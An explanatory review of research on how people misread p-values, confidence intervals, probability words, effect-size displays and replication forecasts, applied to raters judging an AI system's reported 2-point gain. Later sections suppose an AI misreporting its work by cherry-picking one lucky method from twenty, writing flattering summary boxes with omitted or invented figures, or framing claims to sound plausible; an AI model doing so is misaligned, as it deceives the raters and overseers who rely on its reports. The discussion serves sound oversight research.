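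The 64% in the first row covers every result below 0.05, including many far below it, and a result close to 0.03 is weaker evidence than those results taken together. Under the same assumptions, about 4 of the 100 true claims and 9 of the 900 false ones would have a p-value between 0.025 and 0.035, so roughly two thirds of the claims in that range would be false. (The implied Bayes factor is about 4.4, a little above the ceiling of 3.5 given earlier, because every true effect here is exactly the size the tests were designed to detect.) The 3% reading would be correct only if nearly 90% of the claims being tested were true. The rater can't learn that share from the AI's report, but a developer who had checked a sample of the system's past claims could estimate it.

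The replication statement, last in the first table, is wrong in a similar way. Applied to the AI's report, it would mean that a second set of 100 runs had a 97% chance of being significant. Even if the true gain were exactly 2 points, the chance would be about 58%, because an average gain below 1.8 would not be significant. *Adding variances of independent probability distributions to estimate probabilities of replication* (2024) cites an even lower rate from a large project that repeated 97 psychology studies with an average p-value of 0.028, where only 36% were significant the second time.

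### Significance as importance

Many readers also assume that a significant effect is large or important, according to *P values, confidence intervals, or confidence levels for hypotheses?* (2009). The proportion varies between surveys. In those that The Research summarises, 40% of 418 academic psychologists in Spain made at least one error of this sort, but among 164 in Chile and Italy, only 5% confused significance with the size of an effect and 9% with its practical importance.

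Kühberger and colleagues told 133 students in Austria only whether a result was statistically significant, and the students guessed larger effects for the significant results. This guess is reasonable when studies are of similar size and their data equally scattered, because the significant results are then the ones with larger observed effects. It is unreliable when sample sizes differ widely, and an AI system that can easily repeat an experiment may produce samples so large that even a tiny gain is significant.

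### Intervals and error bars

Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014), in *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, wrote an equivalent questionnaire for confidence intervals. They gave it to 442 first-year psychology students, 34 master's students and 120 researchers in the Netherlands. The first-years had never had a class on statistical inference. The questionnaire described a professor's 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.4 for an average, followed by six statements. Hoekstra and colleagues considered all six false. The first-years accepted 3.51 statements on average, the master's students 3.24 and the researchers 3.45. Researchers who rated their own statistical experience highly did no better than the rest.

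One of the statements was that the true average had a 95% probability of lying between 0.1 and 0.4, and 58% of the first-years and 59% of the researchers accepted it. Someone who read the AI's report the same way would conclude that the true gain has a 95% chance of being between 0.2 and 3.8 points. That figure is right for readers who thought every possible gain equally plausible beforehand. But a reader who started with even odds that the method does nothing could be at most 78% sure that it works at all, as calculated earlier, and therefore at most 78% sure that the true gain lies inside the interval, because the interval excludes zero.

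People also overestimate how well an interval predicts the result of a repeat study. In a study by Cumming's team, which The Research describes, 80% of 89 published psychologists overestimated the chance that the average from a repeat would fall inside the original interval. In the long run, that chance is about 83% for a 95% interval like the one in the example, because the second average is also subject to error. Others mistake the interval for the spread of individual results, as described earlier. Hoekstra and colleagues cite work by Fidler in which students, in more than half of the cases, mistook it for something such as the range of observed scores.

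Graphs add a further ambiguity, because an error bar may show either a confidence interval or one standard error in each direction. For *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars* (2005), Belia, Fidler and colleagues asked researchers who had published in psychology, neuroscience and medicine to adjust a figure on a website until the difference between two averages with error bars was just significant (p = 0.05), and received 473 responses. The psychologists' positions corresponded on average to p = 0.017 when the bars were confidence intervals and p = 0.158 when they were standard errors, though a few extreme answers affected the averages. Two standard error bars of equal length that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.16, so many respondents may have relied on a rule of thumb about touching bars.

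### Probability words

An AI system can also express its confidence in words, which people interpret very differently. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines "very likely" as a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" as one below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, showed 13 sentences based on an IPCC report to 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students, and asked what probabilities the report's authors had in mind. A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean a probability below 70%. In general, the volunteers' estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC's definitions are.

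Letting one group open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time helped only slightly. Printing a numerical range beside each term helped more, reducing the share of best estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%. The median reading of "very unlikely" fell from 33% to 17%, still well above the definition. The test sentences may have made this term harder to interpret than usual, because the researchers had reworded four of them to balance the set, creating double negatives such as heat waves being "very unlikely" *not* to become more frequent. However, they found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

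A later study by Budescu's group found the same drift in 24 countries. Fordham University reports that the vast majority of participants took "very likely" to mean around 70%, and that adding numbers doubled how often they read the most extreme terms correctly. *Lost in translation?* found that Chinese readers' interpretations differed more from the official definitions, and from one another, than British readers' did.

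These participants are more like untrained raters than the respondents to the other questionnaires are. Their misreadings would not necessarily make them worse judges of an AI system. If a system writes "very likely" beside claims that are true only 70% of the time, readers who take the phrase to mean 70% will estimate the claims' accuracy correctly.

### Do the questionnaires exaggerate?

Oakes, Haller and Krauss, and Hoekstra's team all used lists in which every statement was supposed to be false, and respondents could answer only "true" or "false". Someone who tossed a coin for each of six statements would accept three on average and have a 98% chance of accepting at least one. So the finding that 97% of Dutch researchers accepted at least one false statement about confidence intervals is about what coin tosses would produce. These lists measure only how often people accept false statements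 ("false alarms" in signal detection), so they cannot show whether respondents were poor at telling true statements from false ones or were generally inclined to tick "true".

García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana raised this objection in 2016, according to The Research. They added two correct statements to the confidence-interval questionnaire and gave it to 313 first-year and 158 master's students in Spain. The first-years accepted correct and incorrect statements equally often, as one would expect of people who have never heard of a confidence interval. The master's students were more likely to accept the correct ones. When the researchers let them withdraw answers, between 20% and 60% did so, depending on the statement.

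Guessing can't explain all of these errors, however. Falk and Greenbaum had 53 Israeli students read an article that warned against the errors, then gave them the explicit option that none of the statements was correct. Gigerenzer and colleagues report that only 13% chose it. When Oakes added the correct definition of the p-value to his list, his psychologists chose it in about 11% of cases. Belia's task had no true-or-false boxes. The errors are real, but figures such as "97% of researchers" are weak evidence of how common they are.

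Critics also object to how answers are marked. One of Hoekstra's statements was that the hypothesis of a zero average "is likely to be incorrect", and 86% of the researchers accepted it. The statement doesn't strictly follow from the interval, but a scientist may well think it true, since few real averages are exactly zero. The 2026 review found questionnaires that offered no correct answer, and some with a wrong answer marked as correct.

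Miller and Ulrich defended respondents who accepted the "95% probability" statement, suggesting that they may have meant, correctly, that the claim came from a procedure that is right 95% of the time. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, reply that one interval belongs to many possible long runs, which have different success rates. In their example, a sample of ten people gives an interval from 0.1 to 0.4. Of all intervals computed this way, 95% contain the true value. But if the sample is 1.4 times as scattered as the population, the interval is unusually wide, and 99.8% of intervals that wide contain the true value. The same interval then has two probabilities, and the theory of confidence intervals gives no reason to prefer one. Morey and colleagues also see no sign in the data that respondents meant what Miller and Ulrich suggested.

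Their logic holds, but the gap in their example is large because the sample is small. With 100 runs, the sample's scatter will seldom be far from the true scatter, so this problem would hardly change how a rater should read the AI's interval, and the odds before the experiment matter much more.

Other defenders of the "wrong" reading call it harmless, because a confidence interval often has the same endpoints as a Bayesian interval, which does give a probability. Hoekstra and colleagues reply that this argument skips an essential step, choosing starting beliefs. They also say that misunderstanding encourages bad practices, such as checking the p-value repeatedly as data come in. This second objection applies mainly to people who run studies, whereas raters only read about them. Hoekstra and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the full impact of the misunderstandings.

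### From faulty definitions to decisions

The questionnaires show that many people define these statistics incorrectly, but not that these people make worse decisions, because respondents marked statements about a result and did not judge a set of true and false findings. A rater who wrongly believes that the p-value is the probability that a claim is false can still rank some claims correctly. Given ten equally plausible claims, all tested on samples of the same size, this rater would put the smallest p-value first, as a statistician would, and so discriminate between them equally well. However, the rater would be poorly calibrated, and so worse at deciding which claims to accept. In the batch of 1,000 claims, this rater would accept all 13 or so with a p-value close to 0.03, feeling 97% sure of each, though about 9 of them would be false.

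It is uncertain whether untrained people hold this belief, since most respondents were students or scientists. Someone who has never seen a p-value may ignore it or be impressed that the report contains one. A little training could even make matters worse. *P values, confidence intervals, or confidence levels for hypotheses?* cites a study by Coulson's team of 330 published authors, many of whom read confidence intervals as if they were significance tests. Those who did not refer to significance interpreted the results far better.

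## Experiments on how scientific results are displayed

Display experiments come closer than questionnaires to measuring the consequences of misreading a statistic. Researchers show the same result to different people in different formats, then ask what they believe, what they would pay or which option they would choose. Many participants are members of the public, who resemble untrained raters more than students and scientists do. A format can improve people's understanding of a result without changing how much they trust it or whether they choose correctly, so experiments need to measure understanding, trust and choices separately.

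### Intervals for averages and for individual results

Inferential uncertainty is uncertainty about an average, while outcome variability is how much individual cases differ. *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) examines what happens when readers confuse the two. It uses a game in which two equally skilled players slide boulders across ice, and the longer slide wins 250 "Ice Dollars". Participants could rent a special boulder, while their opponent had to use a standard one. Standard slides averaged 100 metres and special slides 104, both with a standard deviation of 15.3, so the special boulder would win only 57% of the time. Someone interested only in expected winnings would pay at most 17.5 Ice Dollars for it.

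The researchers recruited 2,400 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They removed 49 who had already taken part in a pilot, and analysed the 1,743 who knew that two standard boulders would each win half the time. Some participants saw 95% confidence intervals for each boulder's average slide distance, which were based on 1,000 slides and extended about a metre either way. Others saw 95% prediction intervals, which cover 95% of individual slides and extended 30 metres either way.

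People who saw confidence intervals estimated their chance of winning with the special boulder at 86% on average and offered 80 Ice Dollars for it. People who saw prediction intervals estimated 67% and offered 50. Both groups were too optimistic, but the confidence interval group was much further off. Their offers roughly matched their beliefs, since a boulder that won 86% of the time would be worth 90 Ice Dollars and one that won 67% of the time would be worth about 43. Most of the overpayment therefore came from misreading the chart, not from choosing a poor offer based on that reading.

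Adding the missing numbers to the caption reduced the chart's influence but did not eliminate it. When captions described both kinds of interval, people who saw confidence intervals in the chart still offered 72 Ice Dollars, while those who saw prediction intervals offered 54. The difference in their estimated chances of winning also shrank, from 1.29 standard deviations to 0.40.

A further experiment, with 1,830 people in the analysis, added two displays. One kept the confidence intervals but widened the axis range to 70 to 130 metres. The other animated a new random slide of each boulder 2.5 times a second, so viewers could see how often the special boulder won. Average offers were 88 Ice Dollars with ordinary confidence intervals, 70 with the wider axis, 52 with prediction intervals and 49 with the animation.

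A display could lower people's offers just by making them sceptical of everything, without improving their judgement. To check for this, Hofman and colleagues showed some participants a much better boulder, which averaged 116 metres and would win 76% of the time. Its true chance of winning was 19 points higher than the weaker special boulder's, but estimates were only 3 points higher among people who saw ordinary confidence intervals and 10 points higher among those who saw prediction intervals or the animation. Displays of individual outcomes therefore made people better at telling a small effect from a large one, although their estimates still reflected only about half of the true difference. The response to confidence intervals was weak partly because many people who saw them with the weaker boulder put its chances close to 100%, which left little room for higher estimates.

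Participants also showed how far they expected the boulders to slide by placing 100 balls into 20 distance bins. Their averages were accurate with every display, but confidence intervals led them to underestimate how much the distances varied. For the weaker boulder, the true standard deviation was 15.3 metres. The participants' answers implied about 11 metres with either confidence-interval display and 17.5 with prediction intervals or the animation.

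### How a correct interval misleads

Readers could make the same mistake with the AI's report in the running example. The method raised the score by an average of 2 points over 100 paired runs, with a standard deviation of 9.2 and a standard error of 0.92. If the differences follow a bell curve, the share of runs that improve depends on the average divided by the standard deviation, which is 0.22, so 59% of runs improve. A reader who mistakes the confidence interval for the spread of individual runs would in effect divide by the standard error instead, get 2.17, and conclude that 98.5% of runs improve.

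The mistake grows with the amount of data. In the table, the average gain stays at 2 points and the standard deviation at 9.2, and only the number of runs changes.

| Runs | p-value | 95% interval for the average | 95% range for individual runs | Runs that improve | Share a misled reader would infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.28 | −1.6 to 5.6 | −16 to 20 | 59% | 86% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.2 to 3.8 | −16 to 20 | 59% | 98.5% |
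| 400 | 0.00001 | 1.1 to 2.9 | −16 to 20 | 59% | over 99.9% |

An AI system that can run experiments cheaply can therefore make an unreliable method look almost certain to help without misreporting anything.

Replacing confidence intervals with prediction intervals would create the opposite problem. The range from −16 to 20 is the same in every row, so a rater who saw only that range could not tell whether a result came from 25 runs or 400. They might reject the claim that the method raises the average score even when the data strongly support it. A rater needs the confidence interval for the average to judge whether the method works on average, and the spread of the runs to judge whether it will help on the next run.

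Participants in the boulder game answered questions only about the next slide, which suits prediction intervals. If the question had been whether the special boulder slid farther on average, they could have answered it quickly from the confidence intervals, which were far from overlapping. Hofman and colleagues did not test that question, and they warn that replacing every confidence interval would lose useful information.

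### Showing the individual data points

*An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (Zhang, Heck and colleagues, 2023) reports three randomised experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and tenure-track faculty. Participants saw the same scientific findings with only inferential uncertainty, only outcome variability, or both, and answered questions about how large and important the findings were. Even these highly trained readers significantly overestimated treatment effects when they saw only inferential uncertainty. Seeing both made their perceptions more accurate and left their other subjective impressions of the results about the same on average. Hiring raters who know statistics would therefore not be enough to prevent this overestimation.

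A chart can show both by plotting each result as a dot behind the average and its interval. In the AI's report, a rater would see 100 dots, about 41 of them below zero, and an interval just above zero. The dots would make it hard to believe that nearly every run improved, and the interval would still show how precisely the runs estimated the average.

The dots also reveal patterns that the average and standard deviation hide. Suppose that 95 of the 100 runs did not change and that five gained 40 points each. The average gain would again be 2 points, the standard deviation would be 8.8 and the p-value about 0.02, so the written report would look almost the same. But a rater who saw five extreme dots might ask whether something had gone wrong in those runs. *Beyond Bar and Line Graphs* (Weissgerber, Milic and colleagues, 2015) points out that many different sets of data can produce the same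 bar or line graph. Its review of 703 articles in leading physiology journals found that most presented such data in bar and line graphs, and rarely in formats that would let readers examine the distribution. Ten years later, *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* (2025) still describes bars with error bars as widespread and recommends showing individual data points. Neither paper bases its advice on a trial with lay readers.

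Bars also cause within-the-bar bias, in which readers tend to think a value inside the bar is more likely than one equally far above its top, although the top marks only the average. Hofman and colleagues left bars out of their charts for this reason, citing Correll and Gleicher's 2014 paper *Error bars considered harmful*, which explored other ways of drawing averages and errors. Alternatives to error bars include violin plots, which are wider at more probable values, and gradient plots, which are more opaque there.

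Experiments have not identified one best chart. In a 2015 experiment, Hullman, Resnick and Adar found that people made more accurate estimates from animated outcomes than from error bars or violin plots. Hofman and colleagues, however, found no significant difference between animations and prediction intervals in either participants' offers or their estimated chances of winning. They suspect that their questions explain the different results. Their participants first estimated the chance of winning with a standard boulder, and the obvious answer of 50% may have kept them from giving the better boulder a lower chance, a mistake that was more common in the earlier experiment. If so, asking raters an easy reference question first might help them as much as a better chart.

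### Effect sizes beside p-values

Printing the effect size next to the p-value is an easier remedy than making a new chart. In *Not a panacea*, Eisenhut, Wiemann and colleagues (2026) tested this on 121 medical students, who each read three fictitious abstracts. One abstract included only the sample size and p-value, a second added the averages and standard deviations, and a third also included Cohen's d, the difference between the averages measured in standard deviations. The researchers varied which abstract came with which information.

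The extra statistics reduced students' errors on only one of the three abstracts, which described a trial of a cholesterol drug. The trial had 7,500 patients per group, a p-value below 0.001 and a tiny effect (d = 0.12). The share of students who inferred clinical relevance from statistical significance fell from 88% with the p-value alone to 61% with all the statistics. Even with the full information, students accepted about two of six false statements on average. Every statement was false, as in many of the earlier questionnaires, so the figures may partly reflect a tendency to tick "true".

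Students also rated the size of each effect from 1 to 5, and their average ratings followed the p-values instead of the effects:

| Abstract | p-value | Cohen's d | Average rating of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol drug | below 0.001 | 0.12 | 3.25 |
| Sense of smell in Cushing's syndrome | 0.04 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Fish oil and blood pressure | 0.09 | 0.38 | 2.12 |

Eisenhut and colleagues suggest that students anchored on the p-value and then adjusted too little. The full statistics did shift ratings in the right direction, lowering them by 1.4 points for the cholesterol drug and raising them by 0.9 for the smell test. However, the abstracts also differed in topic and sample size, and students may have been rating medical importance instead of the standardised difference, so anchoring is only one possible explanation.

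The cholesterol abstract also contained a mistake. The text described the drug as beneficial, but the printed averages showed slightly higher cholesterol in the treated group. About two thirds of the students saw those averages. All the students could leave comments, but none mentioned the contradiction. Some may have noticed it anyway, but a developer should not assume that raters who receive the numbers will check them against the text.

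### The cliff at 0.05

Most of the students also concluded that the non-significant fish-oil result had no clinical relevance, and the additional statistics did not reduce this error. The cliff effect is a sudden drop in confidence once a p-value rises above 0.05. In the running example, an average gain of 1.81 points would give p = 0.049 and a gain of 1.79 would give p = 0.052. The upper limits on the Bayes factor, calculated as before, are about 2.5 and 2.4, so the two results provide practically equal evidence. Labeling one "significant" and the other "not significant" would make them look like opposite findings.

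In surveys published in 2016, Blakeley McShane and David Gal found that most of the researchers they surveyed in medicine, psychology, economics and other fields dismissed or undervalued evidence that missed the threshold for statistical significance. This tendency weakened but did not disappear when the researchers were asked to make a decision based on the evidence, particularly one with personal consequences. The errors people make in describing a result may therefore overstate the errors they would make in acting on it. People who have never learned about the threshold have less reason to treat results just above and below it as very different, unless the summary uses the word "significant".

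### Drug facts boxes

The strongest evidence that a summary can improve choices comes from medicine. Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch, three doctors at Dartmouth, designed the drug facts box, a table that compares the outcomes of people in a trial who took a drug with those of people who did not. Their box for the sleeping pill Lunesta shows that users took 30 minutes to fall asleep, compared with 45 minutes for people on a sugar pill.

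In one trial, 231 adults saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs, one of which was clearly better. For 109 of them, facts boxes replaced the usual summary of risks and side effects. Wiencke reports in *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"* that 70% of this group recognised the better drug as "a lot more effective", compared with 8% of the others. The effect on choices was smaller. Woloshin says in WNYC's *How Well Does A Drug Work?* that 68% chose the better drug with the box, compared with about 30% with standard information. A second trial, with 219 adults according to HealthDay's *Ads Featuring 'Drug Facts Box' Help Educate Consumers*, included a drug to prevent heart attacks. Of those who saw the box, 72% correctly identified how much the drug reduced the risk, compared with 9% of the others. Most people without the box overestimated the benefit at least tenfold.

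These differences are so large partly because the advertisements gave no data on how well the drugs worked. *Risk communication in tables versus text* (Brick, McDowell and Freeman, 2020) tested the effect of the table alone by giving 2,305 people in the UK the same facts in either a table or a paragraph. The facts were about either flu vaccines or antibiotics for ear infections. Readers of the table answered 80% of the comprehension questions correctly, compared with 70% for readers of the paragraph. The benefit appeared at every level of education and numerical skill. After about six weeks, readers of the table remembered 30% of the answers and readers of the paragraph 28%. The table did not change how much people trusted the information or whether they would recommend the treatment.

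Much of the original benefit thus probably came from supplying the missing numbers, though the layout also helped. Brick and colleagues could not test whether better understanding led to better choices, because they deliberately chose treatments with no clear best option. Reviewers disagree about the wider evidence. *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension* reports that a German guideline found only two small eligible trials and made no clear recommendation. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* (2026), which Woloshin co-wrote, describes better-informed choices as an established result of randomised trials.

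Presentation can affect whether people make the right choice. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty* (2025) describes a trial of instructions for a home COVID-19 test. Of the people who read the officially authorised version, 33% failed to quarantine when they should have, compared with 14% of those who read a version that followed established principles of clear communication. The plausible range for the true difference was 6 to 31 percentage points. However, these readers had to follow instructions, which is easier than judging whether a claim is true.

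A box for the AI's claim might state that 59 of 100 runs scored higher with the method and 41 scored lower, and that the average gain was 2 points. This format can mislead readers about sample size. In the trial by Brick and colleagues, about 8% of the people who left comments wrote about sample size, many of them because they took "out of 100 people" to mean that the study had only 100 participants. Readers of the AI's claim could make the opposite mistake and assume that "100 runs" is a way of expressing a percentage, when it is the whole sample.

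### Numerical ranges and vague caveats

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) found that how much admitting uncertainty reduces trust depends mostly on the wording. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read an estimate of unemployment, the number of tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only the estimate, some also saw a range, and some saw a sentence saying that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Average trust in the number, on a seven-point scale, was 4.5 with no caveat, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the sentence.

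Across four experiments with 4,249 people, a numerical range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and an explicit verbal caveat reduced it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the number. Adding "estimated" or "around" did not reduce trust, nor did it make readers perceive more uncertainty. In a test on the BBC News website, 1,531 readers rated an unemployment figure of 3.9%. Those who saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" beside it thought it slightly less certain but trusted it as much as the others.

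In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues found much the same with COVID-19 statistics among 10,519 people in 12 countries. Adding a range of 10% to 34% to a hospitalisation rate of 17% may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but did not affect trust in its source. A vague caveat could lower trust in both. Readers also interpret ranges differently, which the averages don't show. In earlier studies reviewed in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (2019), between 25% and 49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% took them as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence.

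Stable trust is not necessarily desirable in raters, because a wide range should reduce confidence in a number more than a narrow one does. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the unemployment range, and changed the verbal caveat to match, readers' sense of how uncertain the figure was did not change significantly. Their trust in the figure changed only a little, and did not consistently rise or fall as the range widened. They seem to have noticed the range without considering its size. The researchers suggest that readers had no context for judging whether a range was wide. A rater who knows nothing about the test in the AI's report would also lack that context. A comparison such as "typical methods gain 1 to 3 points" might supply it, but these experiments did not include one.

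These experiments measured how willing participants were to believe figures, but none asked them to separate correct figures from incorrect ones. They also concern official statistics and pandemic figures. For an AI's hedging about its own answers, which a later section covers, it also matters whether the AI hedges more often when it is wrong.

### Labels grading the evidence

A range describes the uncertainty in a number, given the data, but not flaws in the study's design. Quality-of-evidence labels are meant to warn readers about those flaws. In *The effects of quality of evidence communication*, Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021) showed 2,140 Americans an infographic on how well eye protection reduces the spread of COVID-19. People told that the quality of the evidence was "low" trusted it 0.25 standard deviations less than people who saw no label, and rated eye protection as 0.19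 standard deviations less effective.

The lower rating for effectiveness can be rational, and need not mean that readers confused weak evidence with a weak effect. Readers who expected little from eye protection should change their minds less when the evidence is poor. The comparison also implies that people do not discount poor evidence on their own the way they do when it is labelled "low". Both effects are small, and the label is a useful correction only if it is right, since readers told that good evidence was poor would presumably have become just as sceptical.

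### When an AI system supplies the summary

The people who wrote these summaries meant them to be accurate. Schwartz and Woloshin filled their boxes with data from the Food and Drug Administration, the American drug regulator, which had already reviewed the trials. When a model writes its own box, the box may use a flattering comparison, omit a harmful outcome or include an invented figure. A clear layout helped people understand true numbers, so it should also help them understand false ones, and nothing in these experiments suggests that it would help a rater detect these faults.

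Using ordinary software instead of the model to build the display removes some of the danger. In the running example, a program could take the 100 differences straight from the log and plot them with the average, both intervals and the number of runs that improved. The model could then not misreport the results, although it might still have chosen which experiment to present.

A plot of every data point does not expose that kind of selection. Suppose the system tried twenty useless methods and reported the one that happened to gain 2 points with a standard deviation of 9.2. The rater would still see about 59 of the 100 dots above zero, as with a method that works, because the plot shows the same lucky runs that produced the p-value. To expose the selection, the display would need to include the other nineteen methods or a new batch of runs that the system could not pick from. In 400 new runs,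 a useless method would show a gain in about 200, give or take 20, while a method with a real gain of 2 points would show one in about 234.

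## Forecasting studies: can people tell which findings will hold up

A replication repeats a study with fresh data that nobody could cherry-pick. Large projects have now tried to replicate hundreds of published findings in psychology, economics and neighbouring fields, and roughly half of the findings failed. Researchers can use these findings to study raters, because there is an independent record of which ones held up. To test whether a summary of the evidence helps people tell good findings from bad ones, researchers can ask a group to predict the outcomes and show the summary to only some of the people in it.

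### A one-line label for the strength of the evidence

Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020) ran the closest direct test of a statistical summary for untrained raters, reported in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*. They recruited people through Mechanical Turk, social media and their university's pool of first-year psychology students, and analysed the answers of 233 who had no PhD in psychology. Each participant judged 27 findings from two replication projects; 14 of the findings had replicated and 13 had not. For each finding, participants read a short plain-language description of the research question, method and key result, said whether they expected the finding to replicate, then rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

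One group saw only the descriptions. The other also saw the original study's Bayes factor, along with what it meant in words, so participants did not need to know what a Bayes factor was. *Want to know whether a psychology study will replicate?* (Singal, 2019) quotes an example: "BF = 11.9. This qualifies as strong evidence."

People who saw only the descriptions predicted 59% of the findings correctly, or about 16 of 27. People who also saw the label predicted 67% correctly, or about 18. Someone who answered "yes" every time would have got 14 right.

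A gain in accuracy can come from better discrimination or from a change in response bias. The Association for Psychological Science's *It Doesn’t Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research* reports that participants beat chance because they could discriminate, and that optimism lowered their scores. The accuracy figures also provide some information about the label, because the set was almost evenly split between successes and failures. In Social Science Space's *What Does It Mean If the Public is Decent at Predicting Replication?* (2020), Hoogeveen and Sarafoglou say that participants predicted success around 75% of the time. The table shows what this implies if all the participants are treated as one rater and exactly half of the findings replicated.

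| Group | Accuracy | "Yes" to findings that replicated | "Yes" to findings that failed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description only, 75% "yes" answers | 59% | 84% | 66% | 0.58 | −0.70 |
| With label, still 75% "yes" answers | 67% | 92% | 58% | 1.20 | −0.80 |
| With label, no bias left | 67% | 67% | 33% | 0.88 | 0 |

Scoring 67% on such a set requires a d′ of at least 0.88. If the label had changed only the bias, the description-only group would also have had a d′ that high, and could have scored as low as 59% only by answering "yes" about 85% of the time or more. The label would also have had to make the other group far more sceptical. A real gain in discrimination is a much more likely explanation.

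The result is encouraging, given that readers in other experiments paid little attention to the width of a numerical range. Labels explained what each finding's Bayes factor meant ("moderate evidence" for some, "strong evidence" for others). But every participant in the second group saw the number and the words together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects, and the words alone might have worked just as well.

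### Plausibility as a cue

Without the label, participants could judge a finding by little except how plausible it sounded. Hoogeveen and colleagues take the participants' above-chance accuracy as evidence that surprising effects are less likely to replicate. Participants were most skeptical of the finding that looking at a picture of Rodin's *The Thinker* makes people less religious. They also doubted that washing one's hands removes traces of past decisions. They believed that people avoid giving to a charity when they hear that much of the money will be spent on overheads, and this finding did replicate.

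Participants' averaged predictions were more accurate than their individual scores suggest. Bayesian Spectacles' *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social Science Studies Replicate* ranks the findings by average confidence. Nine of the top ten replicated and none of the bottom four did. Participants were divided on the other 13, of which five replicated. Someone who accepted the group's prediction on the first 14 and sent the 13 disputed findings to an expert would have made one mistake in those 14. However, the ranking combines both groups, including the one that saw Bayes factors, so some of its accuracy came from them.

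Laypeople can use plausibility as a cue because they have long experience of how people behave. They have no such experience of how a change to a training method affects a test score. A rater's intuition would probably be less useful for judging the AI's claim of a 2-point gain than it was here, so the rater would have to rely more on the label.

### How far the result carries over

More participants would have made the two accuracy figures more precise, but only for these 27 findings. The label helped each person judge about two more findings correctly on average, and that gain could have been noticeably larger or smaller with a different set. The set was also unusual, because the projects chose prominent studies, several with startling claims that a sensible person would doubt. The participants were not typical of the public either, since 54% were first-year psychology students.

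A later study removed some of these advantages. In *Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention*, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave 405 crowd workers the original abstracts of 89 studies with the results removed. As a group, the workers predicted that every study would replicate, so their accuracy was 40%, the share that did.

The two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the gap in their results to any one difference. Wang's workers read academic prose, without results or any measure of the strength of the evidence, and fewer of their studies had replicated. In the earlier experiment, experts had rewritten each study so that a layperson could see what it claimed, and this may have helped as much as the statistics. When an AI system explains its own result in plain language, the rater relies on the system for both the claim and the explanation,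 and the system can give an explanation that makes the claim sound unsurprising.

The statistics in the experiment also came from people with no stake in the findings. An AI system could calculate its Bayes factor correctly and still mislead. If it tries twenty useless methods, it has about a 10% chance of finding at least one with p at or below 0.005. The Bayes factor for p = 0.005 can be as high as 14, so the best method could be labeled "strong evidence". Some selection of this kind also affects published science, and the label still helped. But an AI system that can run thousands of experiments overnight could select much more heavily than any psychologist.

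### Which cues predict replication

The label could help only if findings with stronger original evidence are more likely to replicate. Altmejd and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, tested how well such cues predict replication without a human judge. They trained statistical models on four large replication projects in psychology and economics, and tested them on studies left out of the training. The models classified 70% of the studies correctly. Their AUC was 0.77, meaning that a randomly chosen study that replicated scored higher than a randomly chosen one that did not 77% of the time. The useful features included the original sample size and effect size, and whether the finding was a simple effect or an interaction, in which one factor changes the effect of another.

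An AUC of 0.77 corresponds to a d′ of about 1.0 if the scores follow bell curves. Laypeople with the Bayes factor label had a d′ of at least 0.88 by the calculation above, so one line of text may have helped them do nearly as well as a model using a paper's statistics. This comparison is rough because the sets of studies differ, but it suggests that the usual statistics have limited validity and that no way of displaying them will make raters right 90% of the time.

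Far larger tests followed in April 2026, when SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme funded by the American defence research agency DARPA, released its results. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 865 researchers took part. They drew claims from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018, in fields from criminology to marketing, and tried to replicate findings from 164 of them. About 49% succeeded, meaning that the new data showed a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original.

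Whether a finding held up depends on the criterion used. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues applied thirteen criteria to the same replications and got success rates from 29% to 75%. The typical effect shrank from a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Some shrinkage is inevitable, since they replicated only positive results and luck had inflated some of those. A rater who takes an effect size selected this way at face value will therefore expect too large an effect, even when the effect is real.

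SCORE also examined two other ways of checking a paper. In a reproduction, someone repeats the same analysis on the same data. Of 143 papers checked this way, 74% gave at least approximately the published result. The rate was 91% when the original authors had shared both data and code, and 38% when the checkers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. In a robustness test, at least five analysts each chose their own reasonable analysis of the same data. Across 100 papers, 74% of these analyses led to the original conclusion, 24% were inconclusive or found no effect, and 2% found the opposite effect.

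The programme found that its measures of repeatability and credibility were only weakly related to one another, and concluded that broadly applicable shortcuts are unlikely to exist. Passing one check is therefore weak evidence that a paper would pass the others, and a single badge can't stand for all of them. For example, shared code is a good sign that someone can reproduce the numbers, but that doesn't make it a good sign that the effect will appear in new data. A rater who sees a general "credibility" badge could easily take it as a sign of both.

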